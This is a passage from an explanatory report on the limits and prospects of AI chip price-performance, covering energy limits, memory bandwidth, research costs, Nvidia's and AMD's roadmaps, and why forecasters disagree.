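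The model doesn't forecast prices either. Epoch AI says the final GPUs would deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years of use, but this appears to be a mistake. A chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, so that figure would be right only if the chip cost one dollar. At $10,000, it would deliver 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

### How efficient could silicon become?

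A limit on energy is more useful for AI than a limit on 32-bit speed, because it applies to matrix circuits as well. Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations per joule that a CMOS processor could ever perform. They added the energy that an operation uses in transistors to the energy it uses in wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

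Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy per switch. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. That is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor operating at this minimum would make constant errors, so Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable transistor needs 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

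The estimate of the number of switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during each operation, so 30 is the lowest plausible number. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000.

Ho and colleagues give similar ranges for the wires, with 30 to 3,000 wires per operation, an average length of 12.5 to 190 nm, and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. If every quantity takes the middle value of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, for a total of 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule.

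They then drew random values from all the ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. This is about half the result of the simple calculation because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than their middle value, and the larger amount makes up most of the total.

If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

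Exponential growth would use up a two-hundredfold improvement fairly quickly. The 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's best GPUs has grown 55% a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about 2034, 12 years after the H100's release. At 26% a year, the rate Epoch AI found in 2023 for 32-bit arithmetic without matrix circuits, it would take until about 2045.

Real systems will probably stop short of the limit, because the calculation assumes wires too short to reach separate memory chips. Moving data to and from those chips uses most of the energy in AI systems today. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy stored in their transistors instead of releasing it as heat. Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to such circuits, but engineers would have to completely redesign processors to use them.

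### From an energy limit to a price limit

If chips ever become very cheap, electricity will be the main cost of running them, and a limit on efficiency will become a limit on price-performance. Epoch AI used this idea in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could affect the economy. The ceiling comes from a short calculation:

1. The energy limit is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic.
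2. If the price of electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules.
3. Multiplying these gives about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.
4. Spreading this over a ten-year life gives 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar of hardware.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, and costs $30,000 to $40,000, so the starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. The ceiling on performance per dollar is therefore 100,000 times higher, though Epoch AI considers anything from 1,000 to 10 million times higher plausible.

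Part of the gap between the starting figure and the ceiling comes from measuring them differently. The starting figure uses 16-bit arithmetic and the ceiling uses 4-bit, which accounts for a factor of 16. The ceiling also assumes cheaper electricity, which accounts for another factor of 10. With 16-bit arithmetic and today's electricity price, the ceiling falls to about 10²¹, only 1,000 times the starting figure. Even that is too high, because the calculation leaves out the cost of the chips.

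In *GATE*, progress also slows gradually as hardware approaches the ceiling. The growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so after a tenfold gain towards a 100,000-fold ceiling, hardware improves at four-fifths of its original rate. The table shows the effect if research would otherwise keep price-performance growing at 27.5% a year, the model's initial rate.

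| Improvement | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100,000× | Ceiling at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 9.5 years | 10.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 100× | 19 years | 24 years | 31 years |
| 1,000× | 28 years | 43 years | never |

The ceiling therefore makes little difference over the next decade, because even the lower ceiling delays a tenfold improvement by only two years. A forecaster who expects much slower progress by 2035 needs a reason other than the ceiling.

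### Does memory set a closer limit?

The Asterisk essay proposes that memory bandwidth could limit progress. The bandwidth of standard memory chips had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. The largest training runs already took months and spent much of that time moving data. The essay calculates that if developers would accept no more than a doubling of the time spent moving data, the computation in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

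Training runs soon exceeded this bound. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in training runs has been growing more than fourfold a year, so a single year of growth is enough to exceed the limit for 2030. The calculation applies a single bandwidth limit to the whole training run, but every additional chip comes with its own memory. A developer who doubles the number of chips also doubles the total bandwidth, although the chips then spend more time communicating.

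Memory still limits how much useful work each chip can do, which makes progress more expensive because developers have to buy more chips or costlier memory. According to the essay, the most advanced stacked memory costs $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for standard memory.

### Each improvement costs more

If a new process fits 30% more transistors on each wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) but makes the wafer 30% more expensive, the cost per transistor stays the same. According to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reproduced in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28 nm node and had risen back to roughly its 2005 level by the 3 nm node.

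Developing a new manufacturing process costs billions of dollars, as Kumar (2025) notes in Fortune, and factories have become far more expensive too. *What should the UK do about semiconductors?* (2023) describes chip manufacturing as a technology approaching maturity, with diminishing returns at the frontier.

Chip research has also become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before (18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15).

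*GATE* uses a separate estimate, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022, which implies almost the same figure, 14%. Research spending has to rise faster than the number of researchers, because extra money doesn't buy a proportionate amount of extra research. On the model's default settings, spending has to rise 46% with each doubling of price-performance to keep progress at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates current spending at about $100 billion a year, so after five more doublings it would have to be about $670 billion a year.

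The optimists' best answer is that the industry has paid for such increases before. Moore's law held throughout the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied because companies kept hiring more researchers. Progress could also continue if research spending stopped growing. In *GATE*, hardware efficiency *H* grows at a rate proportional to *H*^(−0.077) when research spending is constant, so growth would fall from 27.5% to 21% a year after a 32-fold improvement. But Epoch AI thinks the exponent could be ten times as large, in which case growth would fall to about 2% after the same improvement. The economic argument is therefore consistent with anything from a mild slowdown to a near-halt.

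Designers can also get more operations out of each transistor, which matters because buyers pay for computation rather than transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that specialised 12 nm chips can beat 7 nm and 5 nm chips on deep-learning tasks. IEEE Spectrum lists advanced packaging among the technologies that could lead to a GPU with a trillion transistors within a decade.

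Progress in AI chips now depends heavily on demand for AI. Kumar argues that AI saved the chip industry from a serious slump and that the end of the AI boom would hurt it badly. In July 2025 he listed signs that companies were pulling back, including paused data-centre projects at Microsoft and reported cuts in GPU orders by Meta, Amazon and Google. There was no general pullback over the next year, and the total 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold.

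If spending on AI chips stops growing, chipmakers will have less money for research, so chips will probably improve more slowly. AI developers will also no longer be able to make up for the slowdown by buying more chips. A projection that holds spending constant while chips improve by 41% a year may therefore be too optimistic.

### The view from inside the industry

Manufacturing limits how fast good ideas turn into better chips. Engineers can't always calculate whether a new material or transistor will work in mass production, so they have to make and test it, and many of these experiments must happen one after another. Any replacement for silicon also has to compete with a technology that manufacturers have refined for decades. Chip companies have long used better computers to design better chips, and their progress has never accelerated without limit. This history is a reason to be cautious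 about forecasts in which AI rapidly speeds up its own hardware progress.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that computation and algorithms together would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-effective for AI to do nearly all human work at a cost comparable to human labor. They expected hardware to contribute only a factor of 10 to 100. Sanders did his doctorate on alternatives to the silicon transistor, advised semiconductor companies and then joined OpenAI. Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK.

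One estimate is based on Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100, which took about three years. A complete eight-GPU system became 3.2 times as fast but cost about 1.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so performance per dollar rose 2.1-fold, or about 27% a year. Fifteen years at that rate would give about a 38-fold improvement.

The threefold gain in speed came in roughly equal parts from more transistors, a faster clock and more operations per transistor in each cycle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected all three to improve more slowly, though they were least sure about operations per transistor, which depend on chip design. Clock speeds had been nearly flat since the mid-2000s. TSMC's recent nodes had each increased transistor density by 74% to 88%, but the company promised only 30% for its 3 nm node and a little over 10% for 2 nm. The price per transistor had risen slightly from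 the A100 to the H100.

They also quoted executives. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2022 that Moore's law now brought a doubling every five years instead of a tenfold gain. ASML's chief technology officer suspected that the next generation of lithography machines would be the last big step of its kind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that they picked these quotations selectively, but argue that executives have strong incentives to sound optimistic. That is less true of Nvidia, which sells chip designs and benefits if customers believe they can no longer rely on better transistors.

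These experts also argue that electricity costs limit how cheap computation can become. The electricity to run and cool an H100 costs about 10 cents an hour, while they assume that large customers rent the chip for $2.50 an hour. If everything except electricity became free, computation would be only 25 times cheaper. Any further reduction would have to come from cheaper electricity or more energy-efficient chips.

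Their strongest claim about forecasts, that industry plans may slip "but plans are never unexpectedly beaten", is mistaken. Chipmakers reached 130 nm three years ahead of the 1994 roadmap. The claim may hold for the dates that a single company promises its customers, but joint roadmaps have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

### How the 2023 extrapolation has done so far

The 27% annual growth rate depends heavily on the choice of a single three-year step. In the same table of Nvidia systems, performance per dollar rose 4.1-fold in the previous step, from the V100 to the A100. Over both steps, from about 2017 to 2023, it rose 8.4-fold, or 43% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the weaker second step as a sign of decline. They also noted that 27% matched Epoch AI's longer trend for GPUs of all kinds, but that trend leaves out matrix circuits.

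Most measurements since then are higher, as the table below shows, but much of the recent gain depends on 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 in late 2025 offered only about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 (2.33 times with 4 bits). The H100's performance per dollar had risen 25% since early 2023, so 8-bit performance per dollar grew about 1.9-fold (1.5 × 1.25) in two and three-quarter years, or 26% a year.

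| Measurement | Growth per year | If it continued for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, A100 to H100 | 27% | about 38× |
| H100 to GB300, 8-bit arithmetic | 26% | 32× |
| H100 to GB300, 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300 | 48% | 350× |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% | 400× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 170× |

So the extrapolation was too low for companies that can use 4-bit numbers and almost exactly right for those that can't. The two GB300 rows compare only two chips at estimated prices, so a small change in price would shift their figures by several percentage points. Still, the difference between the rows supports part of the pessimists' case. Chipmakers have gone from 32 bits to 4 in about a decade, and they can halve that only twice more before reaching a single bit.

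## Why do other experts expect fast progress to continue?

Experts who expect fast progress point out that AI chips no longer improve mainly through smaller transistors. Between 2012 and 2023, Nvidia's chips became about a thousand times as fast at running AI models, and the company attributes only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing and the rest to changes in design. Engineers can't repeat some of those changes, so the optimistic case depends partly on new ideas.

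### Huang's law

"Huang's law" is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Wall Street Journal column that popularised the name in 2020, as quoted in the computing-history newsletter The Chip Letter, defined it as the claim that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", which is only slightly faster than Moore's law. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's 2023 post on Nvidia's blog, describes a much faster rate, with a thousandfold gain in a decade, or a doubling every year.

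Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down this gain at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, lists four factors:

- shorter number formats: 16
- complex instructions, which do many operations at once: 12.5
- better manufacturing: 2.5
- skipping zeros (sparsity): 2

They multiply to exactly 1,000, which matches his chart. The chart runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion.

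But the K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without skipping, the H100 reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second, a 500-fold gain. With 16-bit numbers, it reaches about 1,000 trillion, a 250-fold gain. That is still 74% a year over ten years, so Huang's law mostly holds after these corrections.

The split between the factors depends partly on how the gains are attributed. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats because the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, and the H100 uses a quarter as many bits as the K20X. The Next Platform, a technology news site, counts only the number of bits, so it attributes a factor of 4 to number formats and a factor of 100 to chip architecture.

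The factor of 2.5 also understates manufacturing's contribution. Dally measured that contribution by performance per watt, but new processes also fit more circuits in the same area. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from a 12 nm to a 3 nm process cuts a circuit's power by a factor of 2.3 and its area by a factor of 7. Designers needed the freed space for the matrix circuits that Dally counts as a design improvement.

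### Shorter number formats

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, introduced a 4-bit format. Dally extended his account to a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). He raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3. He also added a factor of 2 for Blackwell's size, because it consists of two pieces of silicon, each as large as a factory can print. In a later lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling the two pieces one GPU. Energy efficiency improved by a factor of only 1,250, so Blackwell's B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X.

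Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which would normally be too few for a good AI model. Nvidia makes them sufficient with two techniques. The first is clipping. Most numbers in a model are close to zero, and a few are much larger. If the 16 values have to cover everything from −0.8 to 0.8, they lie far apart and represent the many small numbers badly. The chip can instead spread them between −0.2 and 0.2 and round anything outside that range to the nearer end. This adds error to the few large numbers but reduces it for the rest. Dally says the best choice of range makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

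The second technique is to choose a separate scale for each group of 16 numbers, rather than one for a whole layer of the model. Each group needs an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number, so Nvidia's 4-bit format (NVFP4) actually uses 4.5 bits per number.

Dally expects number formats to get even shorter and says that some coding methods need less than one bit per symbol. Such codes can save memory and reduce the data a chip has to move, but the chip still has to decode the numbers before multiplying them in the usual way. Going from 4 bits to 2 would double the speed if speed depends on the number of bits, or quadruple it if speed depends on the energy of multiplication. The move from 32 bits to 4 produced a much larger gain, and Dally agrees that the next steps will be harder.

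### Matrix circuits and sparsity

Before a chip calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. According to Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, this takes about 30 picojoules of energy, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used for one 16-bit multiplication and addition.

In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. Its 128 operations use 110 picojoules, but the preparation still takes only 30, so preparation fell to about a fifth of the total energy. In his 2026 lecture, Dally put that share at 11% for the chips Nvidia was then selling. Eliminating the preparation energy entirely would make those chips only about 1.1 times as efficient, so Nvidia has almost used up the second-largest source of its past gains.

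Sparsity works because many of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Developers set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the model to make up for the loss. They store only the other two weights and their positions, which halves the number of multiplications the chip has to do. The method uses a fixed pattern because chips handle irregular data badly. Dally spent four or five years trying to exploit zeros in arbitrary positions before Nvidia settled on this method. Developers who don't prune their models this way get no speedup. Keeping only one weight in four would double the speed again if models still worked well enough.

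### How much of the gain can happen again?

A rough calculation estimates what the same four sources could provide in the decade after Blackwell. It makes the generous assumption that developers can use 2-bit numbers and set three-quarters of the weights to zero, and it assumes that manufacturing improves as much as it did before.

| Source of gain | Ten years to 2023 | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
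| Number formats | 16× | 2–4× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 1.1× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Total | 1,000× | 11–22× |

The total implies growth of 27% to 36% a year, compared with 100% a year in the earlier decade. Dally made a similar estimate in 2024. He expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. He gave no date, but if efficiency keeps growing by 55% a year, as it has for Nvidia's best chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a tenfold gain would take about five years.

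The best reply is that lists of known sources of progress leave out whatever engineers haven't thought of yet. A forecaster making such a list in 2012 could easily have missed circuits built for matrix multiplication. A small test chip built by Nvidia researchers is also some evidence that further progress is possible. Made on a 5 nm process, it performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, while the H100, from the same generation of manufacturing, performs about 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule.

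This tenfold advantage shows that a large gain in efficiency doesn't require better transistors, but part of it comes from halving the number of bits. The test chip is also most efficient at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts, which presumably goes with its slowest clock speed, 152 million cycles per second. At that speed, a customer would need nearly 12 times as much silicon to do the same work as at the top speed of 1.76 billion, and so would save electricity but spend more on chips.

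### Closer memory and bigger packages

Memory may offer more room for improvement than arithmetic. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Designers can therefore save a lot of energy by stacking memory on the processor, or by ordering calculations so that the chip uses each number many times before fetching another.

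Reducing the energy used to move data can improve efficiency only so much, because arithmetic also uses energy. In one of Nvidia's experimental chips, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and moving data used nearly all the rest. Halving the energy for moving data would make that chip about 1.4 times as efficient, and eliminating that energy would make the chip 2.1 times as efficient.

Memory bandwidth has recently grown much faster than its long-term rate of 23% a year. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Its Rubin chip, due in 2026, moves 22 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, because its package contains eight stacks of a new type of memory. Bandwidth therefore grew 60% a year per chip, or 35% a year per large piece of silicon, since Rubin has two and the H100 has one. If this growth continues,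 memory will hold back AI chips less than past trends suggest.

Advanced packaging also lets chipmakers sell more silicon as one product, and TSMC plans packages with ten large compute chips by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *AMD says Instinct MI400X GPU is 10X faster than MI300X* lists AI racks (cabinets of connected chips), and the list shows how much of the planned growth comes from this. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) for 4-bit numbers without sparsity.

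| Nvidia rack | Year | Speed | Compute chips | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2024 | 720 | 144 | 5 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1,080 | 144 | 7.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3,600 | 144 | 25 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 14,400 | 576 | 25 |

Each compute chip becomes five times as fast from 2024 to 2026, which supports the optimists. The fourfold increase in rack speed planned for 2027 comes entirely from putting four times as many chips in the rack. Connecting the chips closely speeds up communication between them, so large models will run better, but the customer must pay for four times as much silicon.

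### Fitting models and chips to each other

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects the biggest gains from designing the model, software and chip together. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that several twofold improvements can combine into a hundredfold one, which would take almost seven independent doublings. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek chose the shape of these experts to suit Nvidia's H100 generation, and Patel says the resulting models run poorly on Google's TPUs.

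Better software alone can make the same chips run AI programs much faster. In his 2026 lecture, Dally said that six months of tuning made H100 chips 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of AI benchmarks. These gains can't continue beyond the chip's peak speed, so a program that starts at 25% of the peak can become at most four times as fast.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same gain twice. Cotra's model multiplies hardware progress by a separate factor for better algorithms. If a developer redesigns an AI model so that it needs a tenth of the operations, the gain belongs in the algorithm factor. Much of Patel's hundredfold improvement would belong there too. Dally separates the two kinds of gain, and he expects a larger one from models (10 to 100 times) than from hardware.

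### Specialised chips on old processes

GPUs still contain circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for 64-bit scientific arithmetic. *Defying Moore* estimates how much a design without them could gain and compares this with the gain from a newer manufacturing process.

For the manufacturing process, it divides a program's running time into three parts, limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays:

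speedup = 1 ÷ (*r*₁/*s*₁ + *r*₂/*s*₂ + *r*₃/*s*₃)

Each *r* is one part's share of the running time, and each *s* is how much faster that part becomes. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits and lets them run 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth doesn't change, because chipmakers can attach the same memory to either chip. In a typical language model, arithmetic takes up 64% of the time, memory 35% and delays 1%. The model then runs only 2.5 times as fast overall, because memory takes up most of the new running time. The highest speedup for such models is 2.9 times, when delays take up 10% of the time and memory 26%.

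The study then simulates Galileo, a specialised 12 nm design. One version has about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 but uses 40% less silicon. It runs models 2.5 times as fast as the A100, trains them 2.2 times as fast and does six to seven times as much work per unit of energy. A larger version runs models 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 and trains them 1.1 times as fast.

These results suggest that design can make up for two or three generations of manufacturing. But nobody has built Galileo, and real chips often fall short of simulations, especially while their software is new. Galileo also has a smaller advantage over the H100, which trains faster on one language task because it switches to 8-bit numbers automatically. Nvidia's chips become more specialised with each generation, which leaves less general-purpose hardware for a competitor to remove.

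Specialisation is also risky. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, does one of its main steps differently from most earlier language models. Dally argues that a chip with the old method built into its circuits couldn't have adapted to the change. Google's TPUs show that specialised chips can succeed commercially, though Google's profit margin could explain all of their apparent price advantage over Nvidia's chips.

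### What the 2026 product plans promise

In January 2026 Nvidia announced that Rubin would run models five times as fast as Blackwell. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives the figures behind this claim as 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, both in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Dally's chart lists the Blackwell B200 at 20, apparently because it counts operations on zeros that the chip skips. Rubin would be only 2.5 times as fast as that figure.

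AMD launched its competing rack, Helios, in July 2026 (StorageNewsletter, 2026). The table gives both companies' claims in petaFLOP/s. The Rubin package figures come from dividing NVIDIA's totals for a data centre with 40,000 GPUs. The AMD figures come from AMD (2026) and AMD's product page.

| Product | Unit | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Package with two compute chips | 50 (35 in training) | 17.5 | 4 |
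| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 packages | 3,600 (2,520 in training) | 1,260 | 288 |
| AMD MI455X | Package | 40 | about 20 | – |
| AMD Helios rack | 72 packages | 2,900 | 1,400 | – |

Nvidia's rack is ahead on 4-bit numbers for running models, and AMD's is ahead on 8-bit numbers. The two 4-bit formats also differ, so equal speeds wouldn't guarantee equally good answers. GPU counts can be confusing too. Lockwood notes that Nvidia has called the same Rubin rack both NVL144 and NVL72, depending on whether it counted each package as two GPUs or one.

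Reports differ on when AMD will deliver Helios. Converge Digest reported that Helios was in full production, with first shipments due at the end of September 2026. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) expected engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

Comparing Rubin with the H100 over four years separates real improvement from changes in number format and size. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the table uses its 8-bit speed in the 4-bit row.

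| Measure | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Change | Change per piece of silicon | Per year, per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 1.0 | 4 | 4× | 2× | 19% |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 2.0 | 17.5 | 8.8× | 4.4× | 45% |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s, training | 2.0 | 35 | 18× | 8.8× | 72% |

The 8-bit row supports the optimists' view. Blackwell brought little improvement over the H100 for customers who need 8-bit numbers, but Rubin is nearly four times as fast as Blackwell in that format. Customers who need 16-bit numbers still gain much less. These figures don't include price, so they can't show how much more computation a dollar will buy.

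Some claims are much larger. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported that Tesla expects its sixth-generation chip to provide 80 times as much computation as its fourth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* claims an even larger gain. Dally credits a single GPU with a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, so most of a 40-million-fold gain can only come from comparing systems with very different numbers of GPUs. A forecaster can't use either claim without knowing the number format and unit used for each side of the comparison.

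### How much denser could chips become?

Transistors could also become much denser before they reach a physical limit. The IRDS roadmap's plans for shrinking them until about 2028 imply roughly a billion transistors per square millimetre, 20 times the density of Nvidia's 2020 chips. After that, engineers could stack layers of circuits. Flash memory, which stores files in phones, already has more than a hundred layers. A block of silicon 30 mm square and 4 mm high could hold a hundred logic layers with about 90 trillion transistors in total, nearly 270 times as many as Rubin.

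Even in that block, each transistor would take up about two billion atoms. If engineers could make the layers about as thin as the transistors are wide, each transistor and its share of the wiring might need only 20 million atoms, which would allow another hundredfold increase.

Progress so far has been slower than the first step requires. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon of at most 858 square millimetres each, so its density is at least 196 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about four times the density of the 2020 chips, but density must still increase about fivefold to reach a billion. If it grows by only 10% a year, as imec's roadmap suggests, this will take about 17 years, until the early 2040s.

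Heat is the main obstacle to stacking. Nvidia's top chip of 2025 uses 1,100 watts, or about 550 for each of its two large pieces of silicon. Stacking a hundred of these pieces would produce 55,000 watts in a block that fits in the palm of a hand. Cooling channels inside the block would help, but the layers would probably also have to run much more slowly or use far less energy per operation.

Stacking also doesn't make each layer cheaper, so it may increase the computation per chip without increasing the computation per dollar. Estimates conflict on whether newer transistors are cheaper. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost per transistor halved between 12 nm and 3 nm, while the figures from International Business Strategies show it rising since 28 nm. Even in the more optimistic estimate, the decline slowed from 16% between 7 nm and 5 nm to only 4% between 5 nm and 3 nm.

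### Alternatives to today's silicon

The alternative closest to production is the stacked transistor (CFET), but imec's chief executive doesn't expect commercial products until 2036.

Optical computing uses light to do arithmetic. A component that lets through 30% of a beam multiplies its brightness by 0.3, and a detector that collects several beams adds up their brightness. The multiplication needs very little energy, but the computer has to turn electrical signals into light and back, which can cancel the energy saving. Nvidia already supports optical cables, but these carry data between machines and do no arithmetic.

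Analogue computing represents numbers as continuous voltages or currents instead of bits. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A grid of resistors can therefore store a model's weights and multiply by them in the same place, which avoids most of the time and energy spent moving data. Electrical noise limits precision, though this matters less now that some models work with 4-bit numbers.

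Reversible computing is the only one of these technologies that could in principle escape the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit.

These ideas make a permanent limit on progress less likely, but they are weak evidence about the next ten years. Nvidia's and AMD's 2026 products use digital silicon circuits for arithmetic. In his 2026 lecture, Dally dismissed computing without silicon as not yet competitive. He works for Nvidia, which dominates the present technology, so he may underestimate the alternatives. But Nvidia also has the money to adopt a better technology and a strong incentive to do so before its competitors.

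### Can AI speed up chip design?

Some optimists expect AI to design better chips, which will then run better AI. Chip design involves enough work for AI to make a difference. Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years of work, and *Defying Moore* gives a typical time of 18 months from the first detailed circuit description to a working chip. Finishing that much work in 18 months would take about 2,000 people.

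Suppose AI shortened the time between chip generations from 24 months to 18, and each generation still doubled performance. Performance would grow 59% a year instead of 41%, and after ten years chips would be about three times as fast as they would have been otherwise. However, faster design doesn't make new manufacturing processes arrive sooner, and each generation might bring a smaller gain if it came earlier.

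Nvidia's chip releases have not sped up so far. The H100 came out in 2022, Blackwell in 2024, and Rubin was due in 2026, each about two years apart. AI may have helped Nvidia's engineers design better chips in the same time, but release dates don't measure that. Dally expects AI agents to take over entry-level programming jobs but not hardware design, and he encourages students to go into hardware.

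## What do the optimists and pessimists disagree about?

Optimists and pessimists about AI chips often measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. They do disagree about whether designers can keep finding improvements, who will pay for research if AI spending levels off, when something will replace CMOS, and whether buyers will benefit when costs fall.

### How Moore's law can end while computing speeds up

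Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, often makes two claims that sound contradictory. In January 2025 he said that Nvidia's systems were "progressing way faster than Moore's Law", as TechSpot reported. In a March 2026 speech (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026), he said that Moore's law "has run out of steam". According to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026), he told a conference in Berlin in October 2026 that the law had basically reached its end, so engineers had to design chips, systems, software and algorithms together.

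Both claims can be true, because Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip and Huang's fast gains are about the output of a whole system. In the March speech he compared Blackwell with the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200. He said better transistors alone would have given about 1.5 times the performance, but a Blackwell rack produced 35 times as many tokens per watt. If both figures are right, a factor of about 23 came from other sources, such as 4-bit numbers, fast links between 72 GPUs and better software. Huang also said that a software update had raised the output of an unchanged system from about 700 to nearly 5,000 tokens per second.

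The 35-fold gain applies to services that answer each user quickly. Peak 8-bit speed per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold between the same generations.

TechPowerUp quotes an older remark in which Huang called the idea that chips become cheaper over time "a story of the past", because wafers now cost much more. This remark is about the price of silicon, so it doesn't conflict with the other two claims.

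### Price-performance as a product of three factors

It helps to write price-performance as a product:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per mm² × FLOP/s per transistor × mm² of chip per dollar

FLOP/s per dollar is FLOP/s per transistor, times transistors per square millimetre, times square millimetres per dollar. FLOP/s per transistor depends on the chip's design and number format. Transistor density depends mostly on the manufacturing process. The area a dollar buys depends on manufacturing costs, profit margins and shortages.

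An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI researchers read, quantifies these factors. It began with Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), which calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers were spending more. On that trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought nobody would pay the larger sum unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. Once spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance improved, about 40% a year, and the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years to repeat.

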